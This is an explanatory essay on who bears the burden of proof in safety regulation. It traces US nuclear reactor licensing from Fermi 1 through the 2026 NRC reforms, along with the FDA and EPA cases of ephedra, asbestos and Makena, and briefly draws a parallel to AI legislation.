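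While it builds, the company prepares a final safety analysis report, which must describe the plant as built. The staff and the ACRS review this report too. This time the NRC holds a hearing only if someone asks for one and raises an acceptable dispute. If the agency then makes the findings in section 50.57, it issues the operating licence, usually for 40 years.

After loading the fuel, the operators start the chain reaction and must hold the reactor at no more than about 5% of its rated power while they check that it behaves as the analysis predicted. At 5%, the fuel contains much less radioactive material than it does after months at full power and gives off much less heat after shutdown, so a mistake in the analysis is likely to do less damage. The operators then raise the power in stages, testing the reactor at each one. These tests are the closest thing reactor licensing has to a clinical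 trial, but they cannot show how the plant would behave in a severe accident, because nobody would deliberately cause one.

A reactor company needs explicit permission to pour concrete, even though a half-built reactor without fuel cannot expose anyone to radiation. A first drug trial puts volunteers at some risk, yet it can start if the FDA does nothing for 30 days. Reactor companies need permission this early mainly because a regulator can easily ask for a different site or a thicker wall before construction starts, but may find it much harder once the company has spent heavily on building.

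### Fermi 1 and the cost of starting early

In 1961 the Supreme Court had to decide whether the AEC could let a company start building a reactor before the agency knew the plant would be safe. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, wanted to build one on Lake Erie, within about 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor would be a fast breeder, which is cooled by liquid sodium and makes more fuel than it burns. Engineers had little experience with the type, and part of the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test in November 1955.

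The ACRS, then an informal committee within the AEC, reviewed the proposal in June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations that clearly showed the reactor to be unsafe at that site, but it thought there was too little information to be sure it was safe. That answer would have favoured the company under a post-market regime, but under the Atomic Energy Act it should have counted against an operating licence. The company, however, was only asking for permission to build. The AEC granted a construction permit that August and at first kept the committee's report from the public. Congress was angry, and in 1957 it made the committee a statutory body and required its reports on reactor applications to be made public.

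Several labour unions challenged the permit. A federal appeals court sided with them in 1960, holding that the AEC needed to settle the plant's safety before construction. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Act let the AEC leave its definitive safety finding until the operating stage. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC had promised not to count the money already spent as a reason to let the plant run.

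Justice William Douglas, in a dissent that Justice Hugo Black joined, did not believe the promise would hold. He argued that once a company had invested millions, momentum would be on its side, and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless plant.

The AEC licensed the reactor, which became known as Fermi 1, to operate in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were slowly raising its power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium through part of the core and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate late in the project to protect the bottom of the vessel in case fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the containment building kept in the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. Repairs took almost four years. The reactor ran again briefly and shut permanently in 1972.

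The accident doesn't settle the argument between Brennan and Douglas. In 1956 the committee mainly worried that a fast breeder might be unstable, or that melted fuel might collect and start a violent new chain reaction. A loose plate was a different problem, and more research before construction might well have missed it. The low power at which the reactor was running and the containment limited the damage.

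Later cases give Douglas partial support at most. In 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality control. An appeal board ordered more hearings, the company produced more evidence, and the plant got its licence. The owners of the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio converted it to burn coal after the NRC stopped work on its safety equipment over quality problems. So an agency can hold up a plant after a company has spent a great deal on it, but a final refusal on safety grounds at that stage is very rare. It's hard to know how often the money already spent made the NRC more willing to accept a repair.

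### The combined licence

Companies disliked the two-step process because they could spend billions on a plant and then face another hearing before they could run it. In 1989 the NRC created a one-step alternative in Part 52, under which it issues a combined licence to build and operate a plant. It can also approve a standard design or a site in advance, so that later applicants do not have to argue about it again.

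A combined licence moves the main safety decision earlier, so the company must finish most of the design before it applies. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 52.97*, a copy of the regulation as it stood in February 2026, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the company will build and operate the plant in line with the licence. The licence contains a long list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion that the finished plant must meet, such as a pump's flow rate. The operators may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion. An opponent can ask for a hearing at that point, but only about whether the plant meets the criteria, not whether they were strict enough.

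The Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to go through the whole process. Its owners applied in 2008 and received combined licences for two new reactors in February 2012. The NRC found in August 2022 that the first, Vogtle 3, met its acceptance criteria, and the reactor entered commercial service in July 2023. A one-step licence suits a company that already knows what it will build. Builders of new kinds of reactor often don't, which is one reason TerraPower used the older Part 50 process.

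### Proving safety without failure rates

When the AEC started licensing power reactors, nobody knew how often their pumps, valves and pipes would fail. Its advisers dealt with this at first by keeping people away. In 1950 an AEC safety committee proposed a rule of thumb for the radius, in miles, of the area around a reactor from which the public should be excluded:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a modern reactor of 3 million kilowatts of heat, the radius would be about 17 miles. A power company could hardly buy that much land near its customers. Reactor builders instead began to enclose the reactor in a containment, a strong and nearly airtight building, and the AEC let them substitute it for much of the distance.

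The AEC could not reliably estimate how likely a serious accident was. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a reactor near a city might kill 3,400 people. The experts they consulted put the yearly chance of a major release anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The AEC could not have licensed any reactors if it had required experts to agree on the probability.

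It asked instead whether the plant could survive particular accidents. Companies worked out the worst accident that engineers thought credible and showed that the reactor could withstand it without harming the public. This became the method of design-basis accidents, in which the company assumes that an accident has happened and has to show that the plant's safety systems would keep its effects within fixed limits.

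The best-known design-basis accident is the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe in a water-cooled reactor. The water escapes as steam, and although the chain reaction stops, the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. The analysis then goes through these steps:

1. The analysts assume that the pipe breaks completely and that the plant loses its outside electricity supply.
2. They assume that one more component fails, and choose whichever failure would make matters worst, such as a diesel generator that doesn't start. This is the single-failure criterion, and to meet it designers install at least two separate sets of pumps and generators.
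3. They calculate how hot the fuel gets before emergency water covers it again. In the NRC's traditional method they use pessimistic inputs, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard figure.
4. They compare the results with the limits in the regulations. The metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), for instance, since at higher temperatures they react rapidly with steam and become brittle.

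A company proves the safety of its full-size plant by calculation, and experiments support parts of that calculation. Engineers heat electrical copies of fuel rods, test pumps and valves, and measure how steam and water flow. From 1978 the NRC and its partners also ran pipe-break tests on LOFT, a small working reactor in Idaho, where the fuel stayed well below the limit.

The other main principle is defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that no single mistake releases the radioactive material. In a conventional reactor the fuel sits inside sealed metal tubes, the tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel inside the containment building. If all of these fail, there are plans to evacuate people living nearby. Having several barriers makes up for the operators' uncertainty about which one will fail.

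Some new designs arrange the barriers differently. The four reactors that the chemical company Dow may build at its Seadrift site in Texas would use fuel in tiny coated particles. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) says the coating gives each particle its own containment, and reports that the developer expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for ordinary reactors. The US government has irradiated and heated such particles for years with good results. But the case for the smaller zone still depends heavily on the factory making billions of particles to the same quality, since a manufacturing fault could weaken many of them at once.

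### Putting numbers on an accident

A plant that can withstand its design-basis accidents may still be unprepared for others. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published WASH-1400, the first full estimate of the chance of reactor accidents. The team found that small leaks and ordinary breakdowns, combined with further failures, contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that licensing had concentrated on. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, causing what was in effect a small leak. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

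Rasmussen's method is now called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an event that disrupts the plant, list the systems that would have to work to keep the core cool, and work out what each combination of failures would lead to. They estimate how often each combination would occur by multiplying the yearly frequency of the first event by the probability of each failure in the combination.

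Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply about three times a century, a frequency of 0.03 a year. It has two diesel generators, and each has a 5% chance of failing when it is needed. If both fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can still cool the core, and that pump fails one time in ten. (These are round numbers for illustration, and a real study would also consider how soon the outside supply returns.) The frequency with which everything fails and the core is damaged is

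0.03 × (0.05 × 0.05) × 0.1 = 0.0000075 a year,

or about once in 133,000 years of operation.

The NRC's usual benchmark for core damage is no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, or 0.0001 a year. This sequence accounts for 7.5% of that, but the benchmark applies to the whole plant, so analysts have to add up all the sequences. Thirteen of this size would total 97.5% of the benchmark.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one diesel failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel or the same mistake in maintenance. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.007:

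(0.05 × 0.1) + (0.045 × 0.045) ≈ 0.007.

The accident becomes nearly three times as likely, about once in 48,000 years, even though each generator is as reliable as before. In 2011, a tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant flooded most of the emergency generators at once, and three cores melted. Calculations that treated the generators as independent would not have accounted for this shared cause of failure.

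The benchmark comes from safety goals that the Commission adopted in 1986. Under these goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, so the goal for prompt deaths came to about 5 in 10 million a year. The goals are policy and do not define adequate protection, and meeting or missing the number does not by itself decide whether a company wins or loses a licence.

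Core damage is too rare for anyone to check the benchmark by watching reactors run. By the rule of three from drug trials, the NRC would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The American fleet, with fewer than 100 reactors, would take more than 300 years to reach that total. Probabilistic risk assessment instead calculates the rate from chains of more common failures, many of which engineers can measure. Plants test their diesel generators every few weeks, for example, so there are thousands of starts to count.

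But the result depends on how complete and accurate the list of chains is. An expert panel that reviewed WASH-1400 in 1978 approved of the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the report's summary. Since then the agency has used risk estimates alongside the older rules, mostly to find weak points and to decide which requirements matter most. The developers of the plants at Kemmerer and Seadrift went further, using the Licensing Modernization Project framework, in which they estimate how often accidents would occur to help decide which ones the design has to withstand.

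### Cost and adequate protection

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC may not consider cost in deciding what adequate protection requires. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had challenged a rule on when the agency could order changes to plants that already had licences. Under the ruling, if a plant needs a particular pump to provide adequate protection, the owner has to install it or shut down. The NRC may weigh cost against extra safety only when it asks for more than adequate protection.

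The court also said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The Act gives no number, so the NRC has to judge how much risk adequate protection allows, and concern about cost could affect that judgement without appearing in the written reasons. Under the ruling, though, a company cannot defend a missing safeguard at a hearing by saying it was too expensive.

The NRC cannot accept a less safe reactor just because a region is short of electricity, whereas the FDA can approve a dangerous cancer drug if patients stand to gain a great deal from it. A cancer patient can refuse the drug, but a plant's neighbours bear its risk whether or not they want its power.

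### Faster reviews since 2024

Congress and President Trump have both pressed the NRC to move faster. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the agency to add to its mission statement that licensing should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The act also lowered fees for some advanced reactor applicants and set a 25-month limit for certain combined licences at existing sites.

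Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, goes further. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. If the agency is late, it loses part of the hourly fees it charges the applicant. The reactor still has no licence, whereas under the 1938 drug law a missed deadline counted as approval. But a deadline can still affect the standard of proof. A reviewer with an unanswered question in the seventeenth month can refuse the application, because the company has the burden of proof, or accept a weaker answer, knowing from the order that the administration wants more reactors.

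It also tells the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in addition to safety. The president cannot change the Act by order, so the 1987 ruling on cost still binds the agency when it decides what adequate protection requires.

The NRC has rewritten much of its procedure under the order. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) dropped a list of environmental findings that hearing officers had to make and allowed the mandatory hearing to take place earlier, so that it would no longer delay the licence. Under a second rule, contested hearings in cases that open from 3 December 2026 start while staff are still reviewing the application. The NRC expects the more complex cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

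An early draft of that second rule would have required opponents to argue the substance of their case before the judges had agreed to hear it. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power and supported faster hearings, objected in *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden*. The NRC dropped the idea, but opponents now have to name the legal requirement they think the company has not met. In its announcement, reprinted by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the NRC says the standards applicants must meet are unchanged. That is consistent with the rule's text, but a group with little money may find it harder to get a hearing, and without a hearing nobody outside the agency tests the company's evidence.

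According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC also published a rule in November 2026 that restricts the ACRS to reviews the agency believes the law requires and directs it to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals. It would still review new designs like Fermi 1, but would lose its power to recommend new rules and its right to a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

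The NRC also has a new set of licensing rules, Part 53. Congress asked for it in 2019 because the agency had written Parts 50 and 52 largely for big water-cooled reactors, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Requirements about water pumps make little sense for a reactor cooled by sodium or helium. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) reports that Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can choose it or keep to the older routes. Part 53 relies more on risk analysis than those routes do and sets fewer detailed requirements for equipment, but the agency must still make the "reasonable assurance" finding set out in the eCFR before a plant may run.

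| | Part 50 | Part 52 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | Construction permit, then operating licence | Combined licence, then a check against listed criteria | Either sequence |
| Design at the first decision | May be preliminary | Mostly complete | Depends on the sequence |
| Written mainly for | Water-cooled reactors | Water-cooled reactors | Any type |
| Who has to prove safety | The company | The company | The company |

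In October 2026 the NRC finalised another rule that lets companies reuse evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that those departments accept different levels of risk and might classify the data. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that applicants would have to meet all its requirements.

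Reviews have become faster. The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority applied in May 2025 to build a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the NRC finished the review in 14 months, four fewer than planned. In November the agency approved construction of the Seadrift reactors after a review on an 18-month schedule, its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). The Vogtle licences took almost four years, but those were combined licences for nearly complete designs, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

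The companies behind the three 2026 projects all applied before Part 53 was available, and none of them is allowed to load fuel yet. TerraPower expects to finish building at Kemmerer by the end of February 2031, while Dow had not decided as of November whether to build. The NRC will not have to make the finding of reasonable assurance under section 50.57 for any of the new designs until one of these companies asks to operate its plant.

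## When the regulator has to prove harm

A company can start selling a herbal pill in the United States without the kind of finding that a reactor owner needs before loading fuel. If the FDA wants the company to stop, the FDA has to make the case. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of companies that already have an approval or a licence. They had to prove their product safe at the start, but after that the drug stays on sale or the reactor keeps running until the agency acts, and the agency has to justify acting.

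### Ephedra

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 covers vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products that do not claim to treat a disease. Under the Act, the FDA can stop the sale of a supplement that presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. The government must prove each element of its case, and the judge in an enforcement suit decides without deferring to the agency.

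The law is a little stricter about ingredients that nobody sold before the Act. A company has to notify the FDA 75 days before selling one, and the government can stop it without proving harm, by showing that there is too little information to be reasonably sure the ingredient is safe. This clause didn't cover ephedra, a plant that contains stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids, because companies were already selling it before the Act.

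People took ephedra mostly to lose weight or have more energy. The industry estimated that Americans consumed as many as 3 billion servings a year, according to testimony to Congress from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the federal audit agency (Crosse 2003, *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*). From February 1993, the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths among users.

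The FDA consulted outside advisers in 1995 and 1996, and in June 1997 it proposed limits instead of a ban. A serving would have had to contain less than 8 milligrams of the alkaloids, and labels would have told people to stop after seven days. In 1999 the GAO reported that there was reason for concern, but that the FDA had relied too heavily on injury reports in choosing those limits. In April 2000 the FDA withdrew the proposed limits on dose and duration.

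Injury reports alone were not enough to prove harm. Suppose that two million people under 45 take a supplement all year, and that one in 10,000 people that age has a stroke each year anyway. About 200 users will then have strokes that the supplement did not cause, and some of them will report it. Many real cases also go unreported. A study for the FDA estimated that the agency heard about fewer than 1% of the injuries linked to supplements. The number of reports could therefore be too high or far too low, and a regulator with the burden of proof can do little with it.

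The companies had better evidence. Metabolife, which made the popular ephedra pill Metabolife 356, had 14,684 records of calls from customers reporting at least one health problem between 1997 and 2002. That was more than six times as many reports as the FDA received about all ephedra products in ten years. The GAO counted 92 heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths in the records, more than a third of them in people who gave an age under 30. Most of the serious cases with details about use involved people who had followed the label. The records were often sketchy and could not prove that the pills were to blame. The company had no legal duty to share them, and in 1998 it told the FDA that it knew of no harm to its customers. Its founder, Michael Ellis, later pleaded guilty to lying to the agency. AI bills that leave the burden of proof on the government could likewise require it to prove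 harm while companies hold the evidence.

In February 2003 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a review that found higher rates of heart palpitations, nausea and psychiatric symptoms among people who took ephedra or ephedrine. The same month Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking an ephedra product, died of heatstroke. That year, before the FDA acted, Illinois banned ephedra and General Nutrition Centers, the country's largest supplement chain, stopped selling it.

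The FDA's ban on ephedra supplements took effect on 12 April 2004, eleven years after the first reports. The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) explains that the agency had to show that the risks outweighed the benefits, but did not have to prove that ephedra had injured particular people. The agency relied on the alkaloids' known effects on blood pressure and heart rate, published studies and the injury reports. The only benefit with decent evidence was modest, short-term weight loss, so even a fairly small risk of stroke was unreasonable.

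Nutraceutical, a Utah company that had sold ephedra since 1988, sued over products with a recommended dose of 10 milligrams a day or less. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling* reports that Tena Campbell, a federal judge in Salt Lake City, ruled for the company in April 2005. She found that the FDA had not shown low doses to be dangerous, and that by weighing benefits it had in effect made the company prove its product did some good.

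The Tenth Circuit reversed the district judge in August 2006. The judges reasoned in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach* (2006) that an "unreasonable" risk has to mean something other than a "significant" one, and that deciding whether a risk is unreasonable requires weighing it against the benefits. The FDA had gathered the evidence and weighed it, so the burden of proof had stayed with the agency. Because the case was a challenge to a regulation rather than an FDA suit against a seller, the judges also deferred to the agency on the science. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case by declining to hear it in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach* (2007).

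The FDA's evidence about low doses was much thinner than its evidence about ephedra in general. A pharmacologist had used data from people given adrenaline infusions, adjusted for the difference in potency, and estimated that even 9 milligrams of ephedrine a day might be dangerous. Several of the FDA's advisers had said in 1996 that they could not identify a safe dose. Not knowing a safe dose would be a good reason to refuse a licence, but it is a weaker reason for a ban when the government has the burden of proof, and Campbell took that view. The appeals judges accepted the same evidence, partly because they were reviewing the FDA's judgement instead of making their own. How far the burden of proof protected the company therefore depended a good deal on how closely the court examined the FDA's evidence.

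The record for ephedra alone eventually ran to more than 130,000 pages. Manufacturers were already selling similar "ephedra-free" pills, many with other stimulants, and the FDA would have had to start again to ban one of those. Congress fixed part of the problem in December 2006, when it required supplement companies to send the FDA the reports they received of serious injuries.

### Asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that the chemical presented an "unreasonable risk". To make a company test one, the EPA first had to show that the chemical might present such a risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. It therefore often needed some evidence about a chemical before it could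 require a company to produce more.

Asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists fire, should have been an easy case, because breathing its dust causes lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) and scarring of the lungs. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action. Its experts reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 the agency ordered a three-stage ban on most products containing it. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

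Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges did not doubt that asbestos was toxic. But the Act required them to check the rule for substantial evidence, which they described as a tougher test than courts usually apply to regulations. It also required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The court read this to mean that the EPA had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, work out its costs and benefits, and show that it was inadequate before considering the next stricter one. The EPA had analysed the complete ban in detail but largely skipped the intermediate options.

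The judges also reviewed the products one at a time. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years and cost $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million a life. The judges criticised the agency for not weighing the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos. AIA/NA, an asbestos industry association, reports that the manufacturers had argued some substitutes were also hazardous and less strictly regulated. The EPA had announced the method behind some of its estimates only after the hearings, when nobody could challenge it.

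Some of these objections were fair. The pipe ban was poor value on the agency's own figures, and an untested substitute can be worse than the product it replaces. But the EPA had already spent ten years on its first attempt, and to satisfy the court it would have had to compare every option for every product. Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency never again tried to use this authority to ban a chemical after the ruling, and that for a long time people regarded the law as a dead letter. That description is more accurate for the 25 years after the ruling than for the years since Congress changed the law.

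Many uses of asbestos therefore stayed legal, although the ban still applied to products that companies had already stopped making. Even without a full ban, American consumption had fallen by 1991 to less than a tenth of its 1973 peak, mainly because workplace regulators had tightened exposure limits and injured workers had won large sums from manufacturers. Most of the workers who won this money were already ill, since the cancers often appear several decades after exposure.

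### Chemicals since 2016

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) notes that the amendments removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency can also order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous.

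The amendments changed the default outcome for new chemicals. From 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The company did not have to run any safety tests, and auditors found in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. Since 2016, a company cannot start until the EPA has made a finding. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If the agency has too little information to judge, it has to limit or forbid the chemical. If the agency misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the chemical stays off the market.

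This is close to the change Congress made to drug law in 1962, though the burden on chemical companies is much lighter. A drug company has to supply trial results, whereas a chemical company mostly submits the information it already has, and EPA scientists often estimate the danger by comparing the new molecule with similar ones.

For chemicals already on sale, the EPA still has to prove its case. In 2020 it finished assessing chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in American use. It banned the remaining uses in March 2024, 45 years after its first announcement, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to switch. In June 2025, under a new administration, the agency told the court hearing challenges to the ban that it would reconsider it, a process it expected to take 30 months, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025).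 It dropped the plan to reconsider the following month.

The EPA's 2024 asbestos ban is still in force. On 19 November 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel dismissed all the challenges because neither the trade associations nor the unions and health groups on the other side had proved that the rule injured them or their members. The judges did not consider whether the EPA had proved its case (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026).

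Another panel of the same court had done so two months earlier for methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that has killed people who used it in closed rooms. The panel struck down the EPA's near-total ban. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) calls this the first appellate ruling on such a rule under the 2016 amendments. The judges held that the EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use, instead of making one finding for the whole chemical as it had done. They also held that the EPA could not assume that workers go without protective equipment where they commonly wear it, and that it had not properly considered alternatives to a ban.

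The EPA had once assessed each use separately. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) describes how a 2020 assessment found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses, and how the next administration replaced that assessment with the single finding. So the agency may be able to rebuild much of the rule, but that will take years. It has asked another court to pause a case about a different solvent, trichloroethylene, until the end of December 2026 while it decides how to respond. The "least burdensome" test is gone, but the EPA still has to defend each restriction, use by use, before judges who may examine the science closely.

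### Makena

Makena, unlike ephedra and asbestos, went on sale with a regulator's approval. It was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one trial of 463 women. Of those who took the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. Fewer early births should mean healthier babies, but the trial was too small to show that directly. The FDA therefore used accelerated approval and required a second trial to confirm the benefit.

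That trial took about nine years to enrol 1,708 women, most of them outside the United States, partly because American women could now get the drug without the risk of receiving a placebo. The results came out in March 2019. Births before 35 weeks were about as common with the drug (11.0%) as with the placebo (11.5%). Serious complications in the newborns were also about as common (5.6% with the drug and 5.0% with the placebo).

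The removal then went as follows:

1. In October 2019, outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing the drug.
2. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw it, and the company asked for a hearing.
3. The hearing took place in October 2022, and this time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
4. In March 2023, the company, by then Covis, offered to stop selling Makena but wanted time to wind down.
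5. On 6 April 2023, the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval with immediate effect.

This took four years, even though the law favored the FDA. To withdraw an accelerated approval, the agency only has to show that the required trial failed to confirm the benefit, not that the drug is useless. Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the first and that the drug might still help those at high risk, and it wanted to keep selling the drug while it studied them. That benefit was possible but unproven, and such an argument would hardly have persuaded the FDA to approve a new drug. If both trials had been in the file in 2011, the FDA would very probably have refused approval, and Covis's predecessor would have had to appeal. Instead, pregnant women continued to receive injections that carried a risk of blood clots and had no demonstrated benefit,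 and the company earned money from each month of delay.

Congress shortened the procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena. The FDA no longer holds a full hearing, but it must explain its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments. If the company asks, the agency must also consult an advisory committee, unless one has already considered the withdrawal. The first drug withdrawn under the new procedure was Pepaxto, for a blood cancer, after patients who took it in the confirmatory trial appeared to die sooner than those on another treatment. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024. This was much faster than Makena's withdrawal, though Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021 and had less to gain from delay than Covis did.

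### The backfit rule

A reactor's owner has similar protection once it has a licence. Under the NRC's backfit rule (section 50.109 of its regulations), the agency generally cannot order a change to an approved plant just because its engineers now think it would be an improvement. The agency has to show that the change would protect the public substantially better, and that the added protection justifies the cost.

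To do this, analysts estimate how much radiation exposure the change would prevent, counted in person-rem, which is the dose to each person added up over everyone exposed. Suppose a new filter would cut the yearly chance of a large release from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, the plant has 20 years left, and a release would cause 2 million person-rem. The expected benefit is

0.00001 × 20 × 2,000,000 = 400 person-rem.

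At $5,000 per person-rem, close to the value the NRC has used in recent years, avoiding 400 person-rem is worth $2 million. If the filter costs $15 million, it fails the test unless the other benefits, mainly avoided damage to land and property, make up the difference.

In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, NRC staff recommended adding filters to the emergency vents of older boiling-water reactors, some of which were the same type as the ones that melted down. The calculated benefits were less than the cost of roughly $15 million per reactor, but the staff argued that the uncertainty in the calculation was a reason to add another barrier. The commissioners declined to order the filters and closed the question in 2015. Uncertainty like this would usually count against a company applying for a new licence.

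The NRC does not have to weigh costs if a change is necessary for adequate protection or to bring a plant into line with its licence. The commissioners adopted this version of the rule after the 1987 court ruling that adequate protection comes before cost. Owners reasonably argue that they built their plants to a design the NRC had approved, and that without some protection any new idea from its staff could cost them millions. But outside these exceptions, the rule lets the NRC hold old plants to a newer standard only when it can show that the gain is worth the money.

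### Davis-Besse

The NRC can shut down a plant if it no longer has reasonable assurance that the plant is safe. If the owner contests such an order at a hearing, the NRC's staff have the burden of proof, because the agency's rules place it on whoever proposes the order.

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the metal tubes through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. If one of these tubes broke off, the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. That August the NRC asked owners of similar plants for information about their tubes, and expected the plants most at risk to do inspections by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

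NRC staff doubted that the plant was safe to run that long, and in November they drafted an order to shut it by 31 December. It would have been the agency's first order to shut an operating plant since 1987. FirstEnergy offered to shut it down on 16 February instead and to take some precautions until then. The NRC accepted and never issued the order, so the plant ran for 47 days past 31 December.

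During the inspection in March 2002, workers found that cooling water had leaked through a cracked tube, and the boric acid in it had eaten a hole about six inches deep through the steel lid of the vessel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was still holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. Engineers later estimated that the lining would have lasted another two to thirteen months. The NRC put the chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, 60 times its usual benchmark. The plant did not run again until 2004.

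The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that concern about FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision. He also concluded that the agency seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. The law allowed it to shut a plant if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding about money and said that the staff had judged the extra weeks of operation to be safe.

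His defence has some force. The staff were worried about cracked tubes and did not know there was a hole in the lid. FirstEnergy had also misled them about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. It paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution for this, and a jury convicted one of its engineers of concealing information. But the staff knew that nobody had properly checked the tubes, and an applicant for a new licence would have had to find out whether such a part was cracked before starting the reactor.

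### The case for selling first

Ephedra, asbestos, Makena and Davis-Besse give a biased picture, because in each case waiting for proof went badly or nearly did. Many more products that companies sell without approval never hurt anyone, and those products do not lead to lawsuits or inspector general's reports.

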